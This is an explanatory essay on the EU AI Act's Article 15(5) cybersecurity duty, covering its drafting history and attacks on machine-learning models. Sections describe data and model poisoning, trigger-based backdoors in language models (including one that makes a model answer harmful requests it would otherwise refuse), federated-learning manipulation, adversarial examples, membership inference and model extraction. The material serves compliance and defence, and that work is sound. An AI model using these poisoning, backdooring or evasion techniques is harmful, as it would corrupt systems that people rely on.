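# AI-specific vulnerabilities in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

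## What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attackers. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and places only transparency and information duties on many other systems. High-risk systems fall in between, and companies may sell them in the EU if they meet a set of product requirements. Article 15 contains the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its fifth paragraph covers cybersecurity.

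A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose in one of the sensitive areas in Annex III, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider must comply, meaning the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

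The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that EU product law has long worked this way. European standards bodies write a standard at the Commission's request. The Commission then checks the finished text against the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains, and if satisfied submits the standard's reference to the EU's Official Journal. From then on it is a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirement. The presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the requirement, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. Providers may ignore the standard and prove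 compliance some other way. The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282.

### The three sentences

The first of Article 15(5)'s three sentences requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ..." by exploiting the systems' vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the official wording.

The Act does not define "unauthorised third parties". Recital 76 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) instead refers to "malicious third parties", though recitals only explain the purpose of the articles and are not binding. The two phrases cover different people, since a security researcher who probes a system without permission is unauthorised but hardly malicious. A job applicant who hides text in a CV to raise its score in a screening tool is a harder case, because the applicant has permission to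 upload the CV. The sensible reading is that permission to use a system does not include permission to subvert it, so the applicant is covered. An employee of the provider who sabotages the training data fits the wording less well, because an employee would not ordinarily be called a third party.

This sentence also does not clearly cover confidentiality attacks, although Article 15(5) names them two sentences later. Someone who extracts patient records from a medical model has not altered its use or outputs in any ordinary sense, and its performance is unchanged. Recital 76 helps resolve this because the attacks on AI systems it describes include attempts to "compromise their security properties".

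The second sentence requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but gives no number or test for what is appropriate. Nolte and colleagues interpret the phrase using the surrounding articles. On their reading, the risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the circumstances are any known or foreseeable ones that may affect cybersecurity. Article 8 also requires account to be taken of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

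On this reading, a provider does not have to make its system unbreakable. Nolte and colleagues argue that the law could not sensibly require this, because nobody can foresee every attack and because attackers adapt to each new defence, so protection against even a known attack is never complete. Article 9 also makes risk management a continuous process, so a level of protection that is appropriate at launch may not be appropriate two years later.

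The third sentence requires technical solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities to include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning (manipulating the data a model learns from), model poisoning (manipulating the model itself or a pre-trained component), adversarial examples or model evasion (inputs designed to make a model err), confidentiality attacks (extracting secret information) and model flaws. "Where appropriate" lets providers skip measures that would serve no purpose. For example, a company that trains its model from scratch has no pre-trained component to protect. But Nolte and colleagues read the sentence as requiring a separate assessment of each part of the system it mentions, so a provider can omit a measure only after assessing the part concerned. They also read the list as non-exhaustive, which means a provider that has dealt with all five items may still have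 another AI-specific vulnerability to fix.

The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. These verbs have no definitions either, but an example gives a fair idea of them. Suppose someone slips false repayment records into the data behind a credit-scoring model:

- The provider prevents the attack by vetting where its records come from.
- It detects the attack by noticing that the model now favours an odd group of applicants.
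- It responds by taking the model out of service.
- It resolves the problem by deleting the false records and retraining.

"Control for" is the least clear term. In statistics it means accounting for a factor's influence, and here it probably means limiting the damage, for instance by sending unusual scores to a human. Most of this work happens after an attack has begun, and much of it after the system is on the market. That fits Article 15(1), which requires consistent cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle.

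### How the list grew

Nolte and colleagues trace the idea of resilience to attack to the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, in which an expert group appointed by the Commission placed it under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission still grouped it with robustness and accuracy in its 2020 White Paper, and moved it to cybersecurity only in its 2021 proposal for the Act.

The 2021 proposal had a shorter list of AI-specific vulnerabilities than the final Act. The European Union's Official Journal prints the proposal's text beside the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, and comparing both with the final Act shows where each term came from.

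| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | prevent, control for | adds detect, respond to, resolve | all five |
| Items | data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | adds model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, and "model evasion" beside adversarial examples | all of these |
| What attackers try to alter | use, performance | adds behaviour, outputs | use, outputs, performance |
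| Closing words | none | "which could lead to harmful decision-making" | none |

The final list is very nearly Parliament's, but it omits the closing words. The omission matters because those words would have tied at least the model flaws, and on one reading the whole list, to bad decisions. A confidentiality attack need not produce any decision. Without the closing words, a provider cannot dismiss a weakness on the ground that the system's decisions stay sound.

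The final text left out some of what Parliament wanted. Parliament proposed that Article 15(1) require security "by design and by default", but the final paragraph has no such phrase. It also wanted the rule on systems that keep learning after sale to cover "malicious manipulation of inputs used in learning during operation". The final rule covers only feedback loops, in which a system's possibly biased outputs influence its later inputs. This second omission probably leaves no gap, because the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Inputs that a deployed system learns from meet that definition, so corrupting them is poisoning training data.

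### Accidents and attacks

The paragraph just before, Article 15(4), deals with robustness to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" inside the system or in its surroundings. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and its slightly different images throw off a diagnostic model, that is a robustness problem, whereas doctoring the images to fool the model is a cybersecurity problem. Machine-learning researchers, however, would call resistance to doctored images "adversarial robustness".

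The Act requires AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attackers, so on paper the standard for faults is higher. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this higher duty of care is justified because faults are mostly within the provider's control, while the provider has less control over what outsiders do.

This is a plausible justification for the difference in wording, but the drafting record offers little evidence that it was the actual reason. In 2021 the Commission proposed unqualified resilience in both paragraphs. One of Parliament's amendments then put "as resilient as possible" into the robustness paragraph, while another revised the cybersecurity paragraph but kept "resilient". Neither amendment includes a stated reason. The difference may have arisen only because Parliament edited the two paragraphs separately. It may also matter little in practice,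 since Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of both robustness and cybersecurity, and the same risk-management rules apply to both.

The amendment on robustness also introduced "technical and organisational measures", but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, which is unusual for EU security law. Nolte and colleagues cite the General Data Protection Regulation and the NIS 2 Directive on network security, which both require technical and organisational measures. They leave open whether providers have an implied duty to take organisational measures for cybersecurity. They point out that Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to take both kinds of measure to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions. The verbs in Article 15(5) also weaken the case for a purely technical reading, because it is hard to see how a company could respond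 to an attack without someone whose job is to respond.

Article 15(5) also clashes with the definition of a cyber threat in the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which covers any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems or harm their users. Nolte and colleagues observe that this definition includes accidents as well as attacks. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so far as the certificate covers them. A certificate that also covers accidents does no harm, so the mismatch matters less than whether the certificate covers threats like data poisoning at all. Article 42(3), added in 2026, provides a similar route through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security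 law for products with digital elements.

### What makes a vulnerability AI-specific

The list in the third sentence applies to "AI specific vulnerabilities", another phrase the Act does not define. Recital 76 hints at its meaning by separating attacks on "AI specific assets", such as training data sets and trained models, from attacks on the system's other digital assets or the underlying computing infrastructure.

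Nolte and colleagues propose a more precise test, under which a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a non-AI model would remove it. They define a non-AI model as one that follows rules written by human experts and cannot infer how to get from input to output. A model that learns its rules from data still counts as AI.

One test of whether a vulnerability is AI-specific is whether it would disappear if the model were replaced with a set of written rules. If an intruder uses a stolen password to log in as an administrator and change the system's settings, the vulnerability is not AI-specific, because the password would still work after the replacement. The provider must still deal with it under the first two sentences of Article 15(5). If the intruder instead uses the password to tamper with the training data, there are two vulnerabilities. The weak login would remain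 after the replacement, but the model's dependence on its data would not. The test therefore works only if the provider examines the two separately.

Under this test, a poisoned training set is an AI-specific vulnerability because hand-written rules need no training, so the vulnerability disappears when they replace the model. The test must stipulate, however, that the rules are not based on the poisoned data. If experts wrote them after studying the same corrupted records, the poison would survive the replacement, and the test would exclude an attack that the Act lists by name.

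The spam filter is the most troublesome of the three. (Spam filters are not normally high-risk, but the same reasoning applies.) Suppose a filter blocks messages containing any word on a list that a person wrote. Senders learn to evade it by misspelling the words, but on Nolte and colleagues' definition the filter is not AI, so Article 15(5) does not apply to it. Senders also evade a filter that learned from examples, by changing their wording. If the word list replaced that filter, they would still evade it, so by the test the vulnerability is not AI-specific, although model evasion is on the Act's list.

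The test can still work if the vulnerability is described more narrowly. The exact message that fools the learned filter might not fool the word list, and in that sense swapping the filter for the list removes the weakness. But the result then depends on how narrowly the vulnerability is described, and a provider could choose the description that suits it. The test is also hard to apply to systems that written rules cannot replace. Nobody can write rules that recognise faces as well as a trained model does, so swapping the model for rules would remove the vulnerability mainly by giving up a working face recognition system.

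The test needs a non-AI replacement to compare against, but even the line between AI and written rules has become less clear. In 2026, legislators added a list to the Act that sorts AI systems for the bodies that assess them. The list includes systems based on "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems", so some systems built on hand-written knowledge count as AI.

The test is still useful, mostly for weaknesses that Article 15(5) does not list. The Act already classifies the five items it names as AI-specific, and no test should overrule that. For unlisted weaknesses, the result can be checked against recital 76 by identifying which asset the attacker exploits. A wrong result also matters less than it might seem, because a vulnerability that fails the test still falls under the general duty in the first sentence of Article 15(5).

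### When the duty applies, and the fine for breach

Article 15(5) does not yet apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. According to the regulation's recitals, the rules were postponed because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

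A high-risk system that was on sale or in service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a company lawfully sold even one unit before that date, it may keep selling the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is odd from a security standpoint, because attack methods will keep improving while an old design stays exempt, and a provider that reworks the design to keep up may become subject to the full set of requirements.

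The same regulation removed machinery from the Annex I products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A provider that breaches Article 15(5) can be fined through Article 16, which requires providers to make sure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Under Article 99, in the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine for breaching Article 16 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. The 2026 regulation kept these maximums and extended the lower-figure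 rule to somewhat larger companies, which it calls small mid-caps. When authorities set a fine, they must also consider, as appropriate, the "technical and organisational measures" that the company had taken, so treating Article 15(5) as a purely technical duty could count against a provider.

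## Attacks that change what the model does

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using parameters, numbers that a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Data poisoning and model poisoning corrupt the model, while an adversarial example leaves it unchanged.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, defines these attacks more fully than the Act does. So does *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST.

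### Data poisoning

The attacker adds false records to the training data or changes existing records. The training program cannot distinguish the false records from the rest, so it fits the parameters to all of them.

Some attackers want to make the model useless for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which attackers added spam full of words common in legitimate email to the training data. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked genuine messages. Other attackers want a wrong answer only in a few chosen cases, and they don't always need to control the labels on the data. An attacker targeting a malware detector can submit doctored files to a public scanning service and let antivirus software label them.

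Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day, after users had trained it to post offensive messages. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from public input after release, so attackers could easily feed them poisoned data.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. It classified images without the patch normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

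*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the size of their training data makes large models fairly safe from poisoning. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of that data, and for a large model even a tiny share is more text than an attacker could plausibly supply. Most of the team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

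The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

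One hundred documents did not reliably backdoor any of the models, but 250 worked at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier experiment had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model here would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

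The pattern also held for other behaviours. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to implant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety rules. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting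 any text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The more important result for Article 15(5) is that clean data did little to weaken the attack. Suppose a provider fine-tunes a hiring tool on a million records and can vouch for 99.9% of them. The remaining 0.1% is 1,000 records, four times the number of documents that was enough for the attack in the study. A small unverified share is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the provider should ask how many records an outsider could have written.

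Several defences exist, and most work better against crude poisoning than against a backdoor:

- Monitoring a model's accuracy catches attacks that damage it across the board, but a backdoored model passes.
- Filtering removes records that look unusual or that lower accuracy when added. Vassilev and colleagues report that it works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, which the attacker in the 2025 study did not.
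- Splitting the data into separate parts, training a model on each and letting the models vote limits the damage, because each false record reaches only one model. Applying such methods to very large models remains difficult.
- Checking digital fingerprints shows whether a web page has changed since the publisher of a dataset listed it. This stops an attacker who buys an expired web address and replaces the page, but not one whose text was there from the start.

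The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, and the NIST taxonomy also limits it to training data. The draft standard also includes data used in inference (running the finished model) or retrieval. In retrieval, a system looks up documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. If someone changes a dose in a guideline that a hospital's assistant looks up, the assistant may repeat the wrong dose even though its parameters are unchanged. Correcting the guideline fixes the problem, whereas a model trained on the false dose may need retraining.

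Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoned retrieval data as indirect prompt injection instead. That classification would not fit easily in the draft standard, which defines indirect prompt injection as planting instructions, because a false dose in an altered guideline is not an instruction. The standard's wider definition of data poisoning covers it. Under the Act, the altered guideline is probably not data poisoning, but it may well be an input designed to make the model err, and the general duty of resilience covers it in any case.

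### Model poisoning

A model poisoner changes the model directly or changes something that goes into it. The most common worry is that an attacker will build a backdoor into a model and offer it for public download, since most providers fine-tune a large model that someone else has trained rather than train their own from scratch.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove the backdoor. It adjusts the parameters to fit the provider's own examples, so if the trigger never appears in those examples, the training does not directly correct the hidden behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

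Attackers can also exploit federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. Suppose ten hospitals take part and the server averages their changes. A dishonest hospital can multiply its change by ten so that, after averaging, the shared model moves by the full amount the attacker wanted. The server can reject changes that look unusual or cap their size, but attackers can disguise their changes as normal ones, and caps usually make the model somewhat less accurate. Most backdoors planted this way fade if the dishonest participant stops taking part regularly.

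An attacker can also exploit the steps between testing and use. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Researchers have produced language models that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful once compressed. A provider that ships a compressed model should therefore test that version, because testing only the full version would miss the attack.

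Finding a backdoor in a finished model is hard. Some tools search for a pattern that reliably forces one particular answer, but they are generally designed for a fixed trigger, and newer triggers can change from one input to the next. Another approach trains a second model to recognise backdoored ones, which can require thousands of example models. A provider that finds a backdoor can try to remove it by retraining the model or cutting out parts of it. Vassilev and colleagues call robustness to poisoned supply chains a critical open problem. They also suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the harm its outputs can do, a precaution that does not depend on finding the backdoor.

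The Act describes model poisoning narrowly, as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". This description fits the downloaded model well, but not an intruder who breaks into the provider's server and edits the finished model's parameters, because the finished model is not a component used in training. The dishonest hospital is also hard to classify, since it has altered neither the shared training data nor a pre-trained component.

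CEN-CENELEC's definition includes both cases, giving model parameters, model architectures, training processes and pre-trained components as examples. The NIST taxonomy also includes both, because it defines model poisoning by the attacker's control over the model and its parameters. Nolte and colleagues likewise go beyond the Act's literal words, explaining its term as manipulation of the trained model. Given the general duty of resilience, the narrow wording probably does little harm. The main risk is that a provider working from the Act's list alone might check the components it downloads but not its own servers.

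Data poisoning and model poisoning also overlap. Suppose someone plants false text on the web, a developer unknowingly trains a model on it, and a provider builds that model into a hiring tool. The developer has suffered data poisoning, but the provider has the same problem as if someone had tampered with the model. The provider usually cannot clean the training data because it does not have them, so it has to rely on testing the model and choosing its supplier carefully.

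The draft standard separately defines a model deserialization attack, which exploits the step of turning a saved file back into a working model. Some file formats can hold program code as well as numbers, and malicious code in the file may run as soon as someone loads it. The code could steal passwords from the provider's computer without changing the model's predictions, so the attack is much closer to ordinary malware than to a backdoor. Scanning the file for suspicious code can help detect this attack but not a backdoor, which consists of parameters that look like any others.

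### Adversarial examples and model evasion

With an adversarial example, the attacker touches only the input. The model works exactly as trained, but the input makes it give a wrong answer. Researchers usually write the classic case like this:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph, and f(x) is the model's output for it, assumed to be correct. The attacker adds a change δ (delta) that alters the output. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, must not exceed a limit ε (epsilon). Size can mean the largest change to any pixel, the number of pixels changed or a measure of the overall change.

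Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight of 0.05 and adds the results. A score above zero means "speed limit" and a score below zero means "stop". A photograph of a stop sign scores −0.3. If an attacker raises every input by 0.1, each one adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the score, and all 100 add 0.5. The score rises to 0.2, so the model classifies the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

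The attack works because all the changes push the score the same way. If each input moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.05. A model can therefore perform well under random noise, which is a matter of robustness under Article 15(4), and still fail against an attacker. More inputs make the attack easier. With 10,000 inputs of the same weight, changing each by 0.001 would move the score by 0.5, and a person looking at the picture probably wouldn't notice.

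For very small changes to an image, a modern image model behaves much like a simple sum. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, make a small change and repeat. Attackers without that access can send the model many inputs and study its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts. Such attackers can also train their own model and attack that, since an input that fools one model often fools another. Keeping a model secret therefore gives limited protection.

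The defences have a poor record. In one study researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and in another they broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Vassilev and colleagues consider three approaches the most promising:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs.
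- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the commonest answer. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but only for some inputs, and it also tends to lower accuracy.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that no change within the limit will alter the output. It is costly and does not yet scale to today's large models.

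Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on clean inputs with accuracy under attack. The difference alone can mislead, although Nolte and colleagues describe a smaller difference as better robustness. A model that scores 60% on clean images and 58% under attack has a much smaller gap than one that scores 95% and 70%, but it is less accurate in both conditions. A provider should report both figures, along with the attack used and the limit on how much it could change the input. Researchers still disagree about whether making a model more robust must make it less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off inherent, while Nolte and colleagues cite research on both sides.

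The Act uses "adversarial examples" and "model evasion" as two names for inputs designed to make a model err, and it doesn't limit how much an input may be changed. The NIST glossary doesn't set a limit either. It defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The draft standard defines the two terms separately. An adversarial example must include a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input, while model evasion covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of input.

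The word "small" in the draft's definition would exclude much of what real attackers do. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including by people wearing masks or using deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service. None of these is a small change to a picture. A study of a commercial phishing-page detector found that attackers cropped, masked and blurred images instead of making carefully calculated changes. Size is also hard to judge in text, where adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The draft gives no measure or threshold for "small".

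The draft counts wigs and blurred images as model evasion, so the standard would omit them only where it refers to adversarial examples alone. A provider that reads the narrower definition might test its face recognition system against faint pixel noise but not against wigs.

In another respect, the draft's definition of an adversarial example is wider than the Act's. The Act requires an input "designed" to cause a mistake, whereas the draft requires only a small change that leads to unwanted behaviour. Read literally, the draft's definition includes a speck of dust on a camera lens, although a note to it mentions deliberate crafting or selection. The draft also defines model evasion broadly. An attacker who plants a backdoor alters correct behaviour on a class of inputs, those containing the trigger, so the same attack could count as both poisoning and evasion. The two overlap because the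 attacker has to corrupt the model first and then supply the trigger.

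## Confidentiality attacks, model flaws and prompt injection

Poisoning and evasion make a system misbehave, but a confidentiality attack can leave it working normally because the attacker only wants information. The Act includes model flaws in its list of attacks, although a flaw is a weakness rather than an attack. Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text that a language model reads, is not on the list.

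### Confidentiality attacks

CEN-CENELEC defines a confidentiality attack as one that compromises the confidentiality of an AI system, for instance by extracting, inferring or reconstructing sensitive information. The target may be the training data, the model's parameters or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model). The draft standard lists membership inference, model inversion and model extraction as examples.

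In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was included learns that the person has HIV.

Membership inference works because a model usually predicts its training examples better than similar examples outside its training data. However, some records are easy for any model to predict, so a good prediction alone is weak evidence that a record was used in training. In the strongest attacks, described in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), the attacker addresses this by training reference models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles.

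Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve. It is a property of a training procedure that involves some randomness, and it means that adding or removing one record barely changes the likely result. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set O of possible results, the procedure A must satisfy:

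P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon, unrelated to the limit on adversarial changes) means stronger privacy, and δ is a small extra allowance. Now let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let O be every result that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. So:

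true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit on the true-positive rate is 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. Random guessing would achieve 1%. If an attacker tested the 100 people in the training data and 10,000 outsiders, they would wrongly flag about 100 outsiders and correctly flag fewer than three members on average. A flag would therefore be weak evidence that someone's data were used in training.

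Unprotected models can be much more vulnerable. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older language model, that identified 66.3% of members at the same 1% false-positive rate. Hayes and colleagues had far less success with models trained on each example only once. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and under realistic conditions the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time (guessing gives 50%). When they halved one model's data and trained on it twice, that figure rose from 62% to 74%. Providers who fine-tune with several passes over a small dataset therefore have more reason for concern than these results for initial training suggest.

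Repetition also matters when an attacker tries to extract information from the training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that preceded each address or number and checked whether it produced the rest. They repeated the training three times.

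| Model | Recovered at 5 repeats | At 10 repeats | At 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.9% | 88.1% | not given here |

The other two models leaked at higher numbers of repeats. Gemma-3-1B leaked 7.7% at 20 repeats and 61.7% at 50, while VaultGemma-1B, which was originally trained with differential privacy, leaked 45.8% at 50. A provider can't assume that the same number of repeats is safe for every model.

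Training with differential privacy at ε = 5 prevented the researchers from recovering any of the secrets in 9,600 attempts. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. At ε = 5 and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula above gives a limit of 148%, which has no effect because it is above 100%. The guarantee also protects one record at a time, so it is weaker still for a phone number that appears in 50 records. Noor and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might recover something.

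With the protection, LLaMA's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%. VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so a provider can't simply choose the most private setting. Capping each example's influence without adding noise preserved accuracy, but LLaMA then leaked every secret that appeared 50 times.

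The study also gives providers a reason to test for membership inference and extraction separately. One membership inference attack that had been very good at recognising training records in a related test was barely better than chance at predicting which secrets the models would reveal.

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer information about its training data. With a face recognition model, an attacker can start from a blank image and keep adjusting it until the model identifies it as a particular person with high confidence. The result may resemble that person, or it may be only a blurred average of the training photographs, in which case the harm depends on how similar those photographs were.

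In model extraction, the attacker copies the model. A simple model that multiplies 100 inputs by fixed weights and adds the results has 100 unknowns, so 100 suitable queries with exact scores are enough to calculate them all. An attacker can't solve a large model exactly this way, but can collect its answers and train an imitation on them. Rounding the scores and limiting the number of queries slow this down. CEN-CENELEC also counts taking the parameters directly as model theft, so copying the model file from a server is the same attack, even without any queries.

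### Theft and the wording of Article 15(5)

The first sentence of Article 15(5) mentions only attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and none of these attacks has to do that. However, an attacker who extracts a copy of a model can use it to prepare adversarial examples that alter the original system's outputs.

Recital 76 covers attacks that only steal information through the words "compromise their security properties", since confidentiality is one of those properties in ordinary security usage. The version of the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. The third sentence of Article 15(5), which is binding, supports the same reading because it requires measures against confidentiality attacks, which would make little sense if the paragraph did not otherwise cover them.

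The drafting is inconsistent, though. *Recital 77*, on the European Commission's website, deals with security assessments under a separate EU law on digital products. Its corresponding passage again mentions only attempts to alter a system's "use, behaviour or performance".

CEN-CENELEC closes the gap by taking its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems from Recital 76, including the words on security properties. The definition also uses the recital's phrase "malicious third parties", which is narrower than the Act's "unauthorized". The draft's introduction keeps the Act's term, and a provider should follow that term.

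Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 15(5) covers theft of the model itself. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, read Article 15 as concerned with how a system behaves under interference, not with preventing theft or copying of its model. They contrast it with Article 55, which expressly requires cybersecurity protection for the most powerful general-purpose models. Nolte and colleagues include the theft of model weights, the model's main parameters, among the threats that Article 15(5) covers. Their reading is better because, as they point out, researchers use "confidentiality attack" for extracting information about either the training data or the model. CEN-CENELEC also classes model theft as a confidentiality attack.

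### Model flaws

Nolte and colleagues object that "model flaws" is vague and has no established counterpart in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a bug, a programmer's mistake. The other items on the Act's list don't depend on bugs. For example, an adversarial example can fool a correctly built model, because many trained models are normally sensitive to small changes. It is therefore unclear whether "model flaws" means only coding errors or something broader.

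One proposal is to read "model flaws" as flaws that enable someone to exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities. This gives providers a sensible place to look, since it excludes errors that no attacker could use, but it leaves the term's scope unclear. If normal sensitivity to small input changes counts as a flaw, the term covers much of what Article 15(5) already lists. Otherwise, someone still has to distinguish flaws from normal behaviour.

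CEN-CENELEC defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system's security, reliability or intended behaviour. This conflicts with a note to the same definition, which states that flaws "exist independently of external attacks". If a credit-scoring model gives its top score to anyone who enters an income far above the range in its training data, but no applicant has noticed yet, the model already has a flaw under the note but not under the definition, which requires someone to exploit the weakness.

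The note must take precedence if "prevent" in the Act is to have any meaning, because a provider cannot prevent the exploitation of a weakness that it is allowed to ignore until someone exploits it. CEN-CENELEC could easily fix the wording by using "can be exploited", as it does a few entries later when it defines an operational vulnerability.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* and reached wording close to the draft's definition. They divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and asked four AI engineers and researchers to label the risks behind them. Two researchers then merged the labels into a list of 40 risk sources. The list has separate entries for "exploitation of model flaws" and confidentiality attacks, both taken from the third sentence of Article 15(5).

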